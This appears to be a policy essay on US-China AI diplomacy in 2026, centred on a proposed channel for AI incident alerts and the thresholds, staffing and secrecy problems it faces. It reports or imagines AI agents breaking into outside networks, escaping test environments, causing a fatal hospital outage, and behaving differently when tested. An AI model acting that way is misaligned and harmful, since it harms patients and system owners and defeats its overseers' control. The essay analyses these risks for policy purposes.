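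On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about AI risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They announced no agreement and did not meet again in that format. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a computer to make that decision, but both published it.

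Little else happened until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This was a promising subject for rivals because both governments would suffer if criminals obtained such models, whichever country was ahead.

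Bessent said on 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting "more transparency" between the two largest AI powers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

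China's Commerce Ministry later counted these talks as the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry also said that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue because they already led the trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Both men meet regularly and can reach their presidents quickly. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks because they are part of the trade talks.

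### Two texts of one agreement

Trump and Xi approved the idea of a channel for AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published the American text late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council released its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

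| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The difference could still cause trouble because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. An official who did not want to report a break-in by an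 ordinary AI agent could claim that it was not an SI incident.

A definition of "incident" would remove that excuse, but neither government published one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would tell the other.

Neither government presented the channel as a step towards slowing down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for development "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*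 (2026)). The two governments had agreed to notify each other of incidents, which rivals can do even if both intend to keep racing.

### A speech, an export rule and a summit

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

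The speech narrowed the September agreement to "serious" incidents and to warnings from the country whose model caused them. Relying on that country is sensible because the developer holds the records, but it leaves open whether a government whose hospital or power station has just failed may use the line to ask if a foreign AI agent is responsible.

On 16 November the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for the trade talks that include the AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account of the meeting included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship, but the American government had not yet published its own account (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best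 option to contain chip row*).

Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included this, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. The only public evidence of the agreement is therefore an American official's statement.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because a leader could ignore it without breaking a published promise, and a commander who approves whatever a computer recommends is still "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless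 governments define which decisions humans must make.

An accident in 1988 illustrates his concern. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system first identified the plane as military and later as civilian. People were involved at every stage, but the crew acted on the mistaken first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly recognised the airliner but said nothing because he thought the cruiser's system was better than his own judgement.

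### Did the November round meet?

It is unclear whether the promised round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Reports of the summit do not describe a separate session on AI, name any participants or list any results. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, scheduled a public discussion for 23 November called *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

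At an earlier Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had named two meaningful outcomes for November: turning the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and creating a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thought both were feasible (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The Chinese account of Shenzhen contains a general promise of more cooperation, which falls short of both outcomes.

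Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for that meeting, and AI safety will have to compete with trade for attention. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese negotiators will spend the weeks before Miami trying to stop further American export controls.

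### What an alert would need

VOA asked several specialists how the channel might work, and their answers differ most on what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

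A break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, some of them trivial, but handling them would give both governments practice, as routine notices did for the Soviet and American risk centres.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The three suggestions are compatible because technical staff could exchange notices about minor break-ins, call their counterparts about serious harm, and alert a president only when nuclear forces or critical infrastructure were at risk.

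Triolo expects the line would also need dedicated technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue on the American side, but its officials do not normally investigate what an AI agent did on a foreign server. For such an investigation they would depend on another agency, which would in turn depend on the company that built the agent.

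Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. Laws in California and New York send these reports to state offices or local authorities, which have no duty to tell Beijing. A federal rule could send the same reports to whoever staffs the channel.

Secrecy is probably the hardest problem, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments handle it. A full account of how an agent escaped from its test environment could reveal how capable the model is, or a security flaw that the other government could exploit. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side volunteers limited information, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating a list of what it must disclose. That would be easier to agree on, but a government could share only unimportant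 cases.

To limit the damage, a victim needs to know only which systems the agent reached, when it was there, which passwords it used and whether it is still active. A notice limited to these facts would reveal little about how the model works.

EconoTimes notes that public statements also do not explain what would happen after an alert. The receiver might have to acknowledge it within a set time, or the sender might have to shut the agent down and preserve its records. The governments might also have to agree on who would tell the public. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an essay written before the White House announced the channel, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular talks would help because officials could settle such details before they need them. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian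 nonprofit that has also proposed a crisis communications system for governments.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a long research task. The agent gets onto the open internet, uses a stolen password to enter the network of a hospital in Wuhan, and changes settings that shut down its admissions system. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies on the way. With the arrangements that existed at the end of November 2026, the warning could fail at each of these steps:

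1. **Detection.** The hospital's technicians see a failed system and suspect criminals. Chinese rules require them to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities within hours, but they can report only the damage. The company has records that would identify its agent, but may not have looked at them. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.
2. **Company to government.** The company works out what happened and calls its lawyers. California's law might require a report within 24 hours if more deaths seemed imminent, but it does not say how the news should get from the state to the federal government.
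3. **Deciding to send.** Officials in Washington have to judge whether this is a "serious incident". A death makes this case easy. If the hospital had lost its booking system for an afternoon, they would have no agreed threshold to apply.
4. **Finding the line.** Nobody has announced which office sends the alert, or whether it needs the president's approval. An official might fall back on calling He Lifeng's staff, who handle trade.
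5. **Writing the message.** The hospital needs to know which accounts to close. Intelligence officials may object to naming the flaw the agent used, and the company may object to describing an unreleased model.
6. **Receipt.** It is the middle of the night in Beijing. If the duty officer has no authority to contact a hospital in another province, the message waits for someone more senior, as Prueher's calls did in 2001.
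7. **Reply.** Chinese officials may ask for the agent's records, for compensation or for proof that the company has stopped the test. Without an agreed procedure, the Americans may take these requests for an attempt to collect intelligence, and the Chinese may take a refusal for guilt.

The first gaps on the list could do the most harm, because they affect how much the receiver can learn from a message. Suppose Chinese officials think the break-in is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate American attack. They believe Washington would send a prompt notice after 90 per cent of accidents and a false one, as cover, after 30 per cent of attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance that it was an accident rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If none arrives, the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

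Now suppose American companies are so slow to report that Washington can send a prompt notice after only 30 per cent of accidents, and Beijing knows it. A notice is then just as likely after an attack as after an accident, so Chinese officials learn nothing from it and still put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent.

The most dangerous case is a mixture of the two, in which Chinese officials expect prompt notices but the US government has not heard from the company. They would then mistake this silence for strong evidence of an attack. Opening the line before companies are ready to report incidents to their governments could therefore make some accidents worse. Until American and Chinese companies have to report quickly, each government could reduce this risk by telling the other how little it may know in the first days of an incident, and by agreeing that either may use the line to ask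 about one.

### Other routes for a warning

In Track 2 dialogues, experts from rival countries meet unofficially. They can discuss subjects that officials avoid and report to their governments afterwards. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to create authorities that could detect and respond to incidents.

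The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants compiled a glossary of AI terms, which seems more useful now that the two governments use different words for their own channel.

Pugwash scientists began discussing missile defence eight years before the ABM Treaty. The AI dialogues may take about as long to produce results, but AI is changing much faster than missiles did. Chan stresses that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that their leaders approve. Scientists can explain why a threshold makes sense, but they cannot promise that anyone will send an alert when a model crosses it.

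The countries' AI safety institutes have the technical staff that Triolo thinks the channel needs, but they do not yet have much of a relationship. China was not a member of the international network of such institutes that ten governments and the European Union were building in 2024. China launched its own association for AI safety and development in early 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. In September 2025 the institute published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Chinese officials may hesitate to send sensitive details to an office that also judges their companies' products.

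A line between two governments also doesn't help third countries. Under the September agreement, no Chinese or American official would have called the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The United Nations could include all countries. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These bodies can assess evidence and discuss principles, but neither exists to relay urgent messages. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes binding UN rules unlikely while he is president.

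Shoker and colleagues offer a list of more modest steps. Their paper came out of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, on confidence-building measures, which are actions that make rivals more predictable to each other without requiring a treaty. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, the participants proposed:

- published descriptions of what each model can do and where it fails
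- labels or watermarks that show where a piece of content came from
- joint attempts to find weaknesses in models, and table-top exercises in which officials rehearse an emergency
- shared data and tests for measuring a model's safety

Tabletop exercises, proofs of origin and shared safety tests would strengthen the incident channel. Officials who rehearsed the Wuhan case would quickly discover that nobody knew whom to call. Labels and other proofs of origin matter because a forged video or voice message could imitate an official during a crisis. Shared safety tests are possible because safety research is partly separate from capabilities research, so a company can share its safety work without revealing all of its capabilities work.

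Sheehan proposes exchanges on how to build test environments that really contain an agent, and on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. This knowledge would make both countries safer. But a laboratory that can test dangerous agents securely can also develop them faster, so some American officials may see even this exchange as help for a competitor.

Shoker and colleagues also explain why a working line may go unanswered. After China refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, some researchers suggested that its armed forces saw such measures as a disadvantage, or as making risky American behaviour seem normal. Another thought Chinese officers feared being blamed for a mistake or bringing their superiors bad news. Fear of blame is easier to deal with than the other motives because an agreed rule can make sending a notice part of an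 officer's job. The two defence ministries are working on their own memorandum on crisis communication. Their working group first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*).

### How much it is reasonable to expect

Optimists value the channel mainly for what it could lead to. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called it a precedent that other countries might follow. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET would be content if each government began by explaining how it saw the risks of advanced AI and what it could do at home to reduce them.

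The channel could also remain symbolic. Two months after the agreement, the public knew of no office, threshold or test message. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline ten weeks after agreeing to build it. That hotline was somewhat easier to open quickly, because the negotiators had spent months preparing and only needed to connect two capitals, whereas an AI channel also needs reports from private companies. The comparison is still a reason to judge the agreement by whether anyone uses the channel.

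Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He favours standards and guidelines instead.

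The gap between the two countries' AI models may be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent early in the year. Near parity in missiles made the 1972 agreements easier to reach, and a narrower gap might eventually make limits on AI easier too. But launchers were easy to count, while it is hard to tell from benchmark scores which country is closer to automating AI research, so each government could believe that it was about to win.

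McGuire's view fits the evidence best when applied to limits on AI development, but it seems too pessimistic about incident notification. A government can name a duty officer or require its companies to report break-ins quickly without giving up any of its lead, and most of the gaps in the hospital case could be closed with measures like these.

### Chips and talk of winning

The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent's Treasury helped draft them. Chinese officials therefore hear from Bessent both that the two countries share a danger and that his government means to keep China behind. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", but added that "we have to be careful".

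American officials reply that the two matters are separate. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries could compete and jointly manage AI risks at the same time, and told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump also distinguishes between the most advanced chips, which he wants to keep from China, and less advanced ones that American companies may sell. Some Chinese experts accept a version of this argument. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that handling chip exports in other meetings might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks.

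The reply is convincing for accidents but much less so for a request to slow down. Even if Chinese officials distrusted American motives, they would want to know that an escaped AI agent was inside a hospital's systems, and American officials would want the same warning. With a slowdown, Chinese officials also have to take chip controls into account, because the controls help determine who would be ahead when it ended.

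The organisation of the talks also makes it harder to keep the incident line separate from other disputes. He Lifeng and Bessent negotiate over AI incidents in the same forum as tariffs, so either government could suspend the AI dialogue to protest against a trade measure, as China suspended military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two governments could protect the incident line by giving it to technical staff outside the trade talks and agreeing in writing that it stays open even if the other talks are suspended. Another dispute could soon arise over chip exports, because Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January.
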